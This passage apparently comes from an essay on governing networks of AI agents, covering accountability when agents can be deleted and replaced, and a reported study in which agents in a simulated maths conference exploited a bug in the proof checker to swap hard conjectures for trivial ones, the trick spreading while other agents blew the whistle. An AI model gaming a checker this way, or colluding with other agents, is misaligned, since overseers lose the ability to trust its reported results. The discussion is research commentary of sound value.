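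The comparison with courts leaves out much of what makes them work, which is that judges and lawyers have reputations, careers and freedom to lose. An agent that its owner can delete and replace in a second may have nothing comparable to lose, so penalties would have to fall on the owner. Evans and colleagues write that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role, while Tomašev and colleagues make a permanent identity a condition of entry. In *Agent networks*, the governance adviser Mark Neely (2026) sides with Tomašev and colleagues on this point. Neely accepts that a person or an AI may fill a role equally well, but objects that a named person must be accountable for the whole system.

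Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Davide Paglieri and others that bears on whether agents would police each other. A group of agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems became too hard, one agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. But some agents began to act as whistleblowers without being told to. They criticised the cheats, tried to alert the conference's organisers and finally staged a boycott.

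The whistleblowers could not punish anyone or call in the experimenters. Paglieri and his co-authors think the whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they'd had those powers. The study did not test this, and Genewein and colleagues warn that agents acting as referees would themselves have to resist collusion and waves of persuasion. A follow-up could give those powers to some groups and not others, then compare how much cheating remained and how often the referees punished honest agents.
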